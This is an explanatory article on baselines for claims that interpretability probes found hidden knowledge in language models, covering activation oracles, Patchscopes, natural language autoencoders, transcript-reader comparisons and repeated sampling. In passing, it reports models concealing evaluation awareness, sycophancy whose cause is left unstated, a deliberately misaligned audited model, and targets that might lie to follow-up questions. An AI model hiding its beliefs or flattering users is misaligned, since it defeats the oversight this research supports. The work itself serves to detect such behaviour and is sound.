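# Baselines for claims that a probe found hidden knowledge in a language model

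## What a claim of hidden knowledge asserts, and what else could explain it

In research on language models, hidden knowledge is information that a model holds but does not state when asked in a specified way. Researchers look for it with probes, which take a model's internal numbers as input and return a label or a statement about the model. Some researchers want to measure how many facts a model has learned. Others audit models before release to find aims or suspicions missing from a model's answers. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation.

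A probe could produce the same output even if the model had no hidden knowledge. The conversation may reveal the fact, the model might have stated it if asked fifty times, or the probe might have produced it on its own. Separate comparisons test these possibilities, and they are needed because of what a probe reads.

### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand entries long, for every token of its input and output. These vectors are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

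$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer below. The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term is computed from the sum of the first two terms, $h'_\ell$, separately for each token, and often adds facts that the model learned in training. The sum across layers starts from $h_0$, an encoding of the input token. An activation late in a conversation can therefore mix information from the conversation with information from the model's weights, the parameters set in training, and nothing in the activation marks which is which. Most disputes over hidden knowledge arise from this mixture.

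The simplest tool is the classifier probe, a small function that predicts a label from an activation $h$. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples and fits the probe to them, often in the linear form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$. The probe can only choose among the labels the researcher fixed in advance.

The other probes are verbalizers, which are language models that receive activations from the model under study (the target model) and describe them in words. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) use a verbalizer with no special training, usually the target model itself. They take an activation from the target's run on one text and write it over the activation at a chosen position in a second prompt. In the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", for example, they overwrite the activation at the question mark. The repetition in the prompt is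 meant to get the verbalizer to put the patched content into words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the verbalizer's computation after the patch can add information that was not in the activation.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, train the reader instead. They put an instruction ("Imagine you are a pirate") before an ordinary question, record the target's activations, and have another language model write questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. They then train a copy of the target to give those answers from the activations. Because the copy could simply read the instruction from the activations at the instruction's tokens, they sometimes withhold those and supply only the activations from the question.

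An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained more broadly, meant to answer any question about the activations it receives. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add two kinds of training task to the LatentQA data: yes-or-no classification questions, and predicting the words just before or after the stretch of text that an activation came from. At each placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, they rescale a target activation $v$ to the length of the existing vector $h$ and add it to $h$: $h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\, v/\lVert v\rVert$. They treat Patchscopes as an untrained activation oracle.

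A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, takes no question as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two models together, a verbalizer that describes an activation in words and a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a small squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, so it needs no labeled answers. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true, and NLA descriptions sometimes contain false details. Before this joint training, both models are trained on summaries of the text that led up to each activation.

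### Three assertions in one sentence

Karvonen and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that plays Taboo. The model was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow set of examples, to lead a user toward the word "tree" without ever writing it. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, takes the activations at the token where the assistant's reply begins, passes them to the oracle and asks for the secret word.

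Suppose the oracle returns "tree", and the experimenter reports that the model knows the word is "tree" but did not say it. This claim is true only if "tree" cannot be recovered from the text, the model does not state "tree" when asked, and the answer came from the activations rather than the probe. Each condition fails under a rival explanation.

| Part of the claim | Rival explanation | How the rival yields "tree" | Comparison that tests it |
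|---|---|---|---|
| "Tree" is not recoverable from the text | The transcript gives it away | The hints describe leaves and bark; the oracle picks up the hints and solves the riddle | Transcript-in-prompt comparison: put the text and the question to a language model, with no activations. Text inversion: rebuild the text from the activations and answer from that |
| The model does not state "tree" when asked | The model would state it if asked often enough, or in another way | One reply in fifty contains the word, and the experimenter looked at one reply | Direct sampling: ask the target model many times and count |
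| The answer came from the activations | The probe supplied it | "Tree" is an easy guess for a secret word in a parlour game | Random-input control: run the same probe on absent, random, shuffled or unrelated activations |

A verbalizer's correct answer may come from hints already in the transcript. If the model has written that the thing stands in one place and drops its leaves in autumn, anyone can name the word, and so can a verbalizer that has picked up those hints from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the target model processes a text about a person called Alice and the experimenter asks the verbalizer for her country of origin. A correct answer might reflect something the target model added to the activations, or the verbalizer might have recovered Alice's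 name and answered from its own knowledge. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues give a language model the input text and the question directly. If it does as well as the verbalizer, the correct answers are no evidence that the activations held anything beyond the text.

How much text the comparison should include depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. An activation at the start of the reply cannot contain a hint that the model has not yet written, so someone asking where the oracle's answer came from should supply the text only up to that point. An auditor who wants to know whether reading activations was worth the effort should supply the whole conversation, since they would have it anyway. Text inversion tests something narrower. A separate model learns to rebuild the input from the activations, and a language model then answers from the rebuilt text. Success shows that the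 answer can be recovered from the activations by way of text, but not that a given verbalizer recovered it that way.

A model that leaves a fact out of one reply may still state it in another, because a language model normally draws each next token at random from a probability distribution. If it reveals a secret word with probability $p$ in each reply, the chance of seeing the word at least once in $n$ independent replies is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.02$, that chance is 2 percent with one reply and about 87 percent with 100. A model may also deflect a plain question but reveal the word when asked to complete a sentence that begins "The secret word is". Anyone who claims that a model "does not say" a fact should therefore specify the prompts and the number of samples.

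Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid resting the verdict on any one answer. They define knowledge relative to a method of scoring candidate answers. For a question $q$, they form every pair of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one and compute

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may use its activations, for instance through a classifier probe. For each question, $K_q$ is the fraction of wrong answers that a score ranks below the correct one. If the correct answer is "tree" and the wrong ones are "flower", "bush", "river" and "house", an external score that ranks "tree" above two of the four has $K_q = 0.5$, and an internal score that ranks it above all four has $K_q = 1$. Gekhman and colleagues say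 a model has hidden knowledge when the average $K_q$ of an internal score over a set of facts exceeds that of every external score by more than a set margin. One of their external scores is the probability that the model responds "True" when shown a proposed answer. If a model never writes "tree" in a thousand sampled answers but reliably gives "True" a higher probability for "tree" than for the wrong words, its knowledge of the answer is not hidden in their sense, although someone who only sampled answers would have concluded that it was.

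Li and colleagues use a related term, privileged information, for information that an experimenter can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box access such as prompting. They take the idea from the philosopher William Alston, who considers knowledge about an agent's state privileged when nobody can observe that state directly. This standard combines the condition on the text with the condition on asking. It is stricter than the definition of hidden knowledge given at the outset, which concerns one specified way of asking. One successful prompt can show that information is not privileged, but failed prompts can only make it more likely that the information is privileged, because no finite list of prompts covers every kind of black-box access. Barez and colleagues discuss a separate idea, the "privileged access hypothesis", which holds that a model has an advantage over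 outside observers in interpreting itself.

The remaining possible source of the answer is the probe itself. A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge and habits, and the question it receives is already informative. When asked for the secret word in a guessing game, it may well produce a short common noun whatever vector is in its prompt. The answer can also come from the computation after the patch, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn about. Classifier probes can mislead too, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a sufficiently expressive classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations hold no information about the property. Gekhman and colleagues accordingly assume that the scoring function was not fitted on the fact under test. Feeding the probe activations that cannot contain the secret gives the rate at which it returns "tree" anyway,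 and the rate on the real activations has to be higher.

The random-input control and the comparison with a reader of the transcript rule out different explanations, so neither can replace the other. An oracle might recover the hints from the activations and solve the riddle itself. It would pass the random-input control, because random vectors contain no hints and it would stop answering "tree". Only the comparison with a reader would reveal the problem, since the reader could solve the riddle from the same hints. A different oracle might guess "tree" half the time regardless of input. If the user has only said hello, a reader of the transcript has no basis for guessing any particular word, so the oracle would look impressive by comparison. Running it on random vectors would show that it guesses "tree" just as often without the real activations.

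### Stored, represented, used

Even a probe result that holds up in all the comparisons doesn't settle what "knows" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three senses. A fact may be stored in the weights, so that the model can draw on it in some conversations. It may be represented at a particular token, so that a probe can decode it from the activations there. Or the model may use it, so that the output would have been different without it. In the Taboo example, all three could be true at once. Fine-tuning put the word into the weights, the activation at the start of the reply may represent it, and it may affect which hints the model gives.

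A model can store information in its weights without representing it in its activations. The Taboo model still stores its word while it helps somebody with a tax return, but the activations in that conversation may carry no sign of it. Karvonen and colleagues also study a model that receives secret instructions in its prompt, written in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The model can decode the instructions, so their content may be represented in the activations even though the weights never stored it. Information can also be represented but not used, since Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

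A successful probe reading is direct evidence only that the information is represented. To show use, an experimenter has to change the activation and watch the output. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the experimenter takes the direction $w$ that a linear probe found for the property and subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

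If the model's hints stop pointing to trees after the "tree" component is subtracted, that component contributed to the hints, provided the subtraction did not also damage other information. If the hints stay the same, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere. The reverse experiment adds the "tree" component to a run of the model that lacks it. If the hints shifted toward trees, that would mean the component holds information the model can use.

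Showing that a model has stored a secret requires a different argument. A probe can find "tree" in the activations when the word appears nowhere in the text, even if the model has not stored it as a secret in its weights. An ordinary model with no secret, given a transcript of somebody else's hints, would work out the answer, and its activations might then represent "tree" just as clearly. The probe would be reading the activations correctly, but the model would be withholding nothing. Inferring a stored secret from a probe's reading therefore requires a text from which a competent reader could not have inferred the word.

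## Giving a reader the transcript instead of the activations

Experimenters use the transcript-in-prompt comparison to test whether a competent reader could have inferred an answer from the text, which is hard to judge by eye. Here, a reader is any model that answers from text alone.

Suppose an activation oracle has answered 100 questions about 100 transcripts. The experimenter gives the reader the same prompts, with the activations replaced by the text they came from. The same grader marks both sets of answers. Only the questions that the oracle gets right and the reader gets wrong can count as evidence that the activations held something beyond the text.

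Averages can hide those questions. If the oracle and the reader each answer 64 of the 100 correctly, they may have solved the same 64. They may also have only 28 in common, in which case the oracle solved 36 that the reader missed. Li and colleagues compare methods with McNemar's test, which sets aside the questions on which both methods are right or both are wrong. If the oracle alone solves $b$ questions and the reader alone solves $c$, a common form of the statistic is

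$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A large value means the split is more lopsided than coin flips would usually produce. The test shows which method is better overall. When $b = c = 36$, it shows no difference, even though the oracle might provide a good deal of information that the reader lacks.

### Choosing the reader and the text

The reader can be the target model, the model the verbalizer was initialized from, or a stronger model. The first two are often the same model in published work, but each choice of reader tests something different.

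When the target model processes the transcript, it recomputes the activations that the oracle received. If the target model fails on a question that the oracle answers, the information may have been in its activations but not in its answer, which is roughly what it means for a model to have hidden knowledge.

The verbalizer's starting model has the same general knowledge as the verbalizer, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the activations. But unlike an ordinary reader, the verbalizer has also been trained extensively to answer such questions briefly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove this advantage by training a reader on the same objective as their oracle, but giving it all the text up to the probed position instead of the activations. In one early run, this reader performed about as well as the oracle,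 although they were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They write that if such a reader matched oracles on every task, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but it would be no more useful than text for monitoring a model.

In practice, an auditor would use a stronger model as the reader. If it does as well as the oracle, the auditor doesn't need the oracle for that question. But the stronger model may have worked out something that the target never did, so its answers are poor evidence of what the target knew.

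The amount of text the reader is given also matters. If the oracle receives the activation at a full stop, a reader given only the full stop is a very weak baseline, because the activation also holds information from earlier tokens. If that reader fails, it shows only that the answer did not come from the probed token itself.

Experimenters can also put the oracle at a disadvantage by giving it too few activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle trained with Karvonen and colleagues' earlier recipe why Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. It matched a reader, Qwen3-8B with the full text, at about 20 activations and scored higher at 50. This is one of the few results in which a verbalizer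 beats a reader with the whole context, but it is modest because 2.10 is a low score and the reader had no training for the task.

### Facts that the reader already knows

Li and colleagues ran the comparison on a test that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. The target model processes a text that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer must supply a related fact, such as the country's currency. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT (latent interpretation tuning), the method that Pan and colleagues introduced with LatentQA. As the reader, they used the same model that served as target and verbalizer, and put the text and the question in its prompt.

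Li and colleagues also tested text inversion. They trained a copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages from an unrelated collection to rebuild a text from the layer 15 activations of all its tokens. They then applied it to the texts in the fact test and gave the reader the rebuilt text. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores for Patchscopes and LIT are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15.

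| Fact requested | Patchscopes | LIT | Reader with original text | Reader with rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
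| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The reader ties with LIT and is far ahead of Patchscopes, even though the scoring favored both verbalizers. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens. LIT had learned in training to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens on a preamble. Patchscopes had one attempt per layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if any attempt was right. With Ministral 8B, a second model of similar size, the averages were 0.68 for the reader, 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

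LIT did beat the reader by a statistically significant margin on both questions about athletes. Privileged information could explain this, but so could the 20-token limit, and with Ministral the reader was ahead on athletes' sports. A tie is expected on a test like this because the target, the verbalizer and the reader can all name the dollar as the currency of the United States, so anything that conveys the words "United States" is enough. Li and colleagues conclude that such a test can detect whether the target's processing has removed information about the input, but not whether the target has added any. They built a separate dataset of invented people to test for added knowledge.

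The rebuilt text worked as well as the original, which shows that the activations of a whole text hold enough of it to answer the questions. Rebuilding from one activation was harder. A reader given those reconstructions averaged about 0.3 with the better of two inversion models, against about 0.1 for Patchscopes when it was also limited to reading from one layer and writing to one. Li and colleagues write that inversion always wins when both sides use a single layer, but LIT at layer 15 scored higher than inversion on athletes' positions (0.68 against 0.58) and sports (0.83 against 0.76). They think the rebuilt text is unlikely to contain anything the target had added, because the inversion model's only objective was exact reconstruction. LIT could therefore have earned its score by recovering the text, but these results don't show that it did.

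Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in the five tests they used to track NLAs during training. They write that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five, so they use the tests to compare NLAs with one another and not with other methods.

Classifier probes need the same comparison, and there the reader can be very simple. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examines four published claims about what language models represent, using readers that mostly just count short runs of characters or words. He calls such a reader's score the floor. If the best possible score is 1, the share of the remaining room that a probe covers is

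$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

In one of the claims, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A reader that counted words in the same conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98, and every probe's accuracy fell within that reader's margin of error. The conversations were role-plays whose writers had been told to let the attribute show, so the activations could add little to the text.

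Another claim, that models represent whether a statement is true, fared much better. On statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, the reader reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 from the wording alone, so a probe's high accuracy there was almost no evidence for the claim. But when Garg trained the reader on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance (0.49), while the published probes reached 0.97, giving $U = 0.94$. Cues in the wording of one subject rarely carry over to another, so testing a probe on a new subject removes much of what a simple reader relies on. A language model could still judge the translations from the text, so Garg's floor rules out shallow cues but not the possibility that a capable reader could reach the same verdict.

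### Reasons that the model has not written down

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, looked for questions whose answers the text would not contain. They had Qwen 3 32B solve arithmetic problems and collected about 2,300 points where its written reasoning changed course, often with the word "Wait". They chose points where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. In one example, the model reached −4006 and then began to verify its last step. They gave the oracle activations from only a few tokens around each point and asked it what the model was missing, unsure about or reconsidering.

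About 10 percent of the oracle's answers, or 230, were both correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then discarded every answer that a reader could also produce from the preceding text, which left about 100, or roughly 5 percent of all its answers. More than half of the oracle's successes were therefore available from the text. The remaining 100 may reflect information that isn't in the text, though this kind of filter misses some text-based answers. If the reader had one attempt at each question, the filter would miss an answer that the reader produces a third of the time in two-thirds of cases.

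They also ran weaker readers on 181 cases. A reader given only the probed tokens got none right, and one also given the user's prompt got 51. Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the oracle outperformed both, but they do not state how they chose the 181 cases. Their conclusion follows if these were cases the oracle had answered correctly. If they were drawn from all 2,300 points, the second reader's 28 percent would be well above the oracle's 10 percent. Either way, the verdict depends heavily on the text supplied, since an experimenter who tried only the probed tokens would have reported that text explained nothing.

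To test for text inversion directly, Jakkli and colleagues also rewrote the earlier reasoning in 15 transcripts to give the model a different reason for turning back, but kept the probed tokens identical. In one, the model was confirming that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the digits beyond the last one. The probed tokens had not changed, so the oracle had clearly taken something from the activations. But the edited text had mentioned the units digit just before those tokens, and the oracle may simply have recovered that phrase. The oracle updated correctly in 8 of the 15 transcripts, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before the probe.

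The oracle did better when it could choose from four possible descriptions of what was happening at a turning point. It picked the right one 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a reader given the same tokens. There were only 15 questions, so the gap is 10 correct answers against 7. Even if the oracle solved everything the reader did and three more, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in four. The reader saw little more than a full stop and "Wait", yet it scored well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the options themselves may have hinted at the answer. A reader given the preceding reasoning would have been a more informative comparison, but Jakkli and colleagues do not report one for this test.

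Jakkli and colleagues also tested the oracle on sycophancy, giving the answer that the user seems to want. They found about 200 questions on which Qwen reliably changed its answer after a hint about the user's preference, and built a test from 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. Qwen's written reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the preference, so recovering the words of the reply would not reveal the cause. They measured AUC, the probability that the oracle scores a sycophantic reply higher than a non-sycophantic one, with 0.5 as chance. They report an AUC of about 0.55 in their summary and 0.60 in the detailed results for activations from the whole reply. A classifier probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but they scored it on its own training data. It may have memorised the examples, so the figure does not show that the oracle missed a signal.

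Bauer and colleagues attribute near-chance results like this to calibration. The oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which keeps accuracy near chance even when the probability of "Yes" rises in the right cases. On their own sycophancy test, drawn from the same source of questions, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy, but Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs. The calibration explanation fits their result only if they computed AUC from the oracle's written answers instead of its token probabilities, because the bias towards "No" also affects an AUC based on yes-or-no answers. The AUC of 0.83 would also need to be compared with the score of a reader given the transcript, because reasoning that works backwards from the user's preference may read differently from other reasoning, even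 if it never mentions the user.

In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics on which Qwen gives censored answers, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They gave the conversation as text to an unmodified Qwen, the reader, and asked it the oracle's questions. Each model had three attempts at each of three topics, and each detected the censorship in five of the nine attempts. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen, so both models had already learned the censored facts.

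The oracle most clearly outperformed a reader when the experimenters had directly altered the activations. They added a vector associated with pirates to Qwen's activations, at a strength low enough that its reply to a friendly greeting barely changed. A language model that read the reply noticed nothing, but the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". This is a demonstration with no error rate, but it shows that a verbalizer can report content that a reader cannot find in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends making tests that control for text inversion standard, along with a run in which the oracle receives no activations.

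### Giving the reader the probe's score as well

Replacing the activations with text shows whether the text can substitute for them. An auditor usually has both and wants to know what the activations add. To measure this, the experimenter compares a reader given only the text with one given the text and the probe's output.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, worked out this design for classifier probes. They were studying parts of speech. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a classifier that knows only the word does well. Imagine activations that encode the part of speech only where a word is used in an unusual way. A probe on these activations would score below the word-only classifier, and an ordinary comparison would count that as a failure, even though the activations supply exactly what the word does not. Hewitt and colleagues therefore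 train one classifier on the baseline $B$ joined to the activation $\phi(X)$, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and subtract:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The design changed the results for ELMo, an early language model. In the usual comparison, ELMo's first contextual layer seemed to provide 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word, and its second 0.16. When both classifiers received the word, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore a loss of information that the word already provided.

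The same design works for hidden knowledge. Suppose a reader gives each transcript $i$ a score $r_i$ for how likely it is that the model is deceiving its user, and a probe gives it a score $p_i$. The experimenter fits two predictors on labelled transcripts, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a number into a probability:

$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta r_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma(\alpha' + \beta' r_i + \gamma p_i)$$

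If adding $p_i$ makes the predictor more accurate on new transcripts, the probe has contributed something. But combining two noisy readings of the same text is often more accurate than using either alone, even if neither contains information the other lacks. A fairer baseline replaces the probe's score with a second text-based score, and only an improvement over that baseline should be credited to the activations.

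The size of the gain also depends on how much improvement was possible. If a reader already scores 0.95, the gain can be at most 0.05. Garg therefore divides the gain by the largest possible gain. In his experiments with small transformers trained on a statistical task, moving to noisier data cut the gain from 0.58 to 0.31 because the data had become less informative. The activations still captured 95 percent of what could be captured, although the raw drop made them look worse.

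There is a theoretical puzzle about how activations could add anything at all. A fixed model computes its activations from the text, so by a result called the data processing inequality they cannot carry more information about any property $Y$ than the text $X$ does:

$$I(\phi(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Hewitt and colleagues answer that the inequality puts no limit on the reader's effort. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original, but somebody without the key can use only the original. A gain from adding activations to the text can therefore mean that the target model has done work that this particular reader did not, and the gain may shrink or disappear with a better reader.

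When the secret $Y$ is stored in the weights $W$, an activation $h$ depends on both $W$ and the text $X$, so the bound becomes $I(h;Y) \le I(X,W;Y)$. A reader without the weights may then be unable to infer anything about $Y$, however capable it is, as when the user has only said hello to the Taboo model. If an oracle beats a strong reader by a wide margin on such a text, either it is getting information from the activation that a better reader would also have missed, or it supplied the answer itself.

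The gain depends on what other tools the auditor has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, and varied the agent's tools. Agents that could talk to the model and read NLA descriptions sometimes found the cause without seeing any training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. When the agent could search the training documents that had caused the misalignment, and had no later training data to distract it, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

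Readers given only the transcript do fail on some tasks, so access to the activations could still help. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine questions about written reasoning on which strong language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance. Narrow classifiers, readers and an agent with interpretability tools each did best on some of the questions. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers in six of seven comparisons. In *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, tracing how a model's output depends on each part of its input outperformed methods with no access to the model's internals, but none of the other interpretability methods tested did.

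### Who made the inference

The main objection to the comparison is that a reader may draw inferences that the model never drew. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form and mentions her late husband's pension. Any reader asked whether she is a widow will say yes. The model may have represented her as a widow while it filled in the form, or it may have handled the pension without making that inference. If a verbalizer gives the same answer as the reader, the tie doesn't show which of these happened. Garg likewise concludes that when a conversation reveals user attributes, high accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model represents them.

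A tie therefore removes the support that the verbalizer's answer seemed to give for hidden knowledge, but it isn't evidence against hidden knowledge. Losing that support doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to know if the user is a widow, because the auditor can read the transcript. A researcher who wants to know what the model had worked out by the time it replied needs other evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend using NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being evaluated, when a simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They give two reasons to prefer activations. First, a follow-up question lets the model look back over the whole conversation and combine clues it had not combined while replying, but they want to know what it believed at the time. The verbalizer receives a single activation, which they speculate makes it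 less able to draw further inferences. Second, a follow-up question relies on the model to answer honestly. Training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation fully, so its description may be honest even if the target model would have lied.

The point about later inference applies to any transcript reader, but the point about honesty applies mainly when the reader is the target itself. A separate model that reads the transcript isn't reporting on itself, so the target can mislead it only through what the transcript contains. A verbalizer's honesty isn't guaranteed either. The NLA verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, and nobody has yet tested the prediction that its training would overcome a tendency to conceal.

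A verbalizer can also infer things that the activation doesn't encode. An activation might represent that the company in a scenario is fictional and that an opportunity for blackmail has come up, without representing that the scenario is a test. A language model given those two facts can easily infer that the scenario is a test, and report this as though the activation had encoded it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this could in principle happen with their verbalizer. Giving the verbalizer only one activation limits the evidence it can combine, but an activation late in a conversation may already combine clues from many earlier tokens.

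Activation oracles are more exposed to this problem than NLAs. The experimenter asks them a specific question, which invites the inference just as a follow-up question would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions something unprompted. Oracles also perform better with more activations. The one that Bauer and colleagues tested needed about 20 to match a reader, and each added activation gave it more of the conversation to reason from. Limiting an oracle to fewer activations thus makes its answers easier to attribute to the target but less accurate.

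A linear classifier probe has much less capacity for reasoning, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it might meet both of their requirements. But a linear probe can still add up clues. If fictional companies and opportunities for blackmail occur mostly in tests in its training examples, the probe can give weight to each and return "test" for an activation that represents only those two clues.

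To separate the model's inference from the verbalizer's, an experimenter needs cases in which the clues stay the same but the model's conclusion changes. Rewriting a prompt to look less like a test changes the clues, so a transcript reader would probably change its answer too. Steering is a better test because it adds a vector to the activations and leaves the prompt unchanged. A reader of the prompt would give the same answer before and after, so any change in the verbalizer's answer must come from the activations. However, the vector may have changed how the model represents the clues rather than the conclusion it draws from them, in which case the verbalizer could still be doing the reasoning.

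## Asking the model directly, many times

A fact that a probe finds is not hidden if the target model's next reply would have included it. To check this, an experimenter can ask the model for the fact many times, in different ways, and count the answers that include it.

### What a count of answers can show

Direct sampling starts with several wordings of the question, because a model may answer one and miss another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how well 13 language models recall facts from Wikipedia, suggests that recall depends on a question's wording because models store facts in ways tied to how they learned them. The experimenter also varies the context, for instance by asking in an empty conversation and again after unrelated questions, and draws many answers under each condition.

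The sampling temperature $T$ matters too. A token to which the model gives probability $p_i$ is sampled with a probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, so at $T = 1$ the experimenter draws from the model's own distribution. Suppose the model's answer can start with one of two words, and it gives the wrong word a probability of 98 percent and the right word 2 percent. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the right word's probability to 0.04 percent, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 12.5 percent. Sampling at a low temperature can therefore make a fact look hidden. A high temperature makes all unlikely words more common, including wrong ones, so a correct answer sampled at a high temperature is weaker evidence of knowledge.

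If one answer states the fact with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent answers states it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. This probability is often called pass@k, with $k$ in place of $n$, as in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), a theoretical study of repeated sampling.

If none of the $n$ answers states the fact, $p$ could still be above zero. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ misses in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

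$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the bound for several sample sizes and the chance of finding a fact that appears in 1 percent of the model's answers.

| Answers drawn | Upper bound on $p$ after no hits | Chance of at least one hit if $p$ is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
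| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

The bound covers only the prompts that the experimenter used. Suppose 20 wordings, sampled 50 times each, produce no hits. The average $p$ over those wordings is then below 0.3 percent, but the bound for any single wording is 5.8 percent, because it rests on only 50 answers. The bound is even weaker for wordings that nobody tried. If the experimenter picked the 20 at random from a large pool, up to 14 percent of the pool could still bring out the fact every time. An experimenter who suspects that the right question would bring out the fact should therefore try more wordings and sample fewer answers to each.

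An experimenter with access to token probabilities can compute the exact probability of an answer without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This figure covers only one wording of the answer, while sampling can also produce the fact in wordings the experimenter did not think of.

Someone must then decide which answers state the fact. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model as a judge and checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. They estimate that exact matching against the reference answer would have found only 19 to 40 percent of the correct answers, depending on the type of question, which would make $p$ look much smaller than it is. The judge rarely accepted wrong answers. On questions about spouses, it accepted an estimated 130 of about 311,000, or about four in 10,000. Even that error rate matters when a claim rests on one answer in 1,000 being judged correct,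 so a person should read that answer.

### Telling a rare answer from a guess

A model that answers often enough will sometimes be right by luck. If it picked at random from 200 capital cities, the correct one would have a 99.3 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 answers. A rare correct answer shows that the model can produce the words, but the experimenter needs a separate check for knowledge of the fact.

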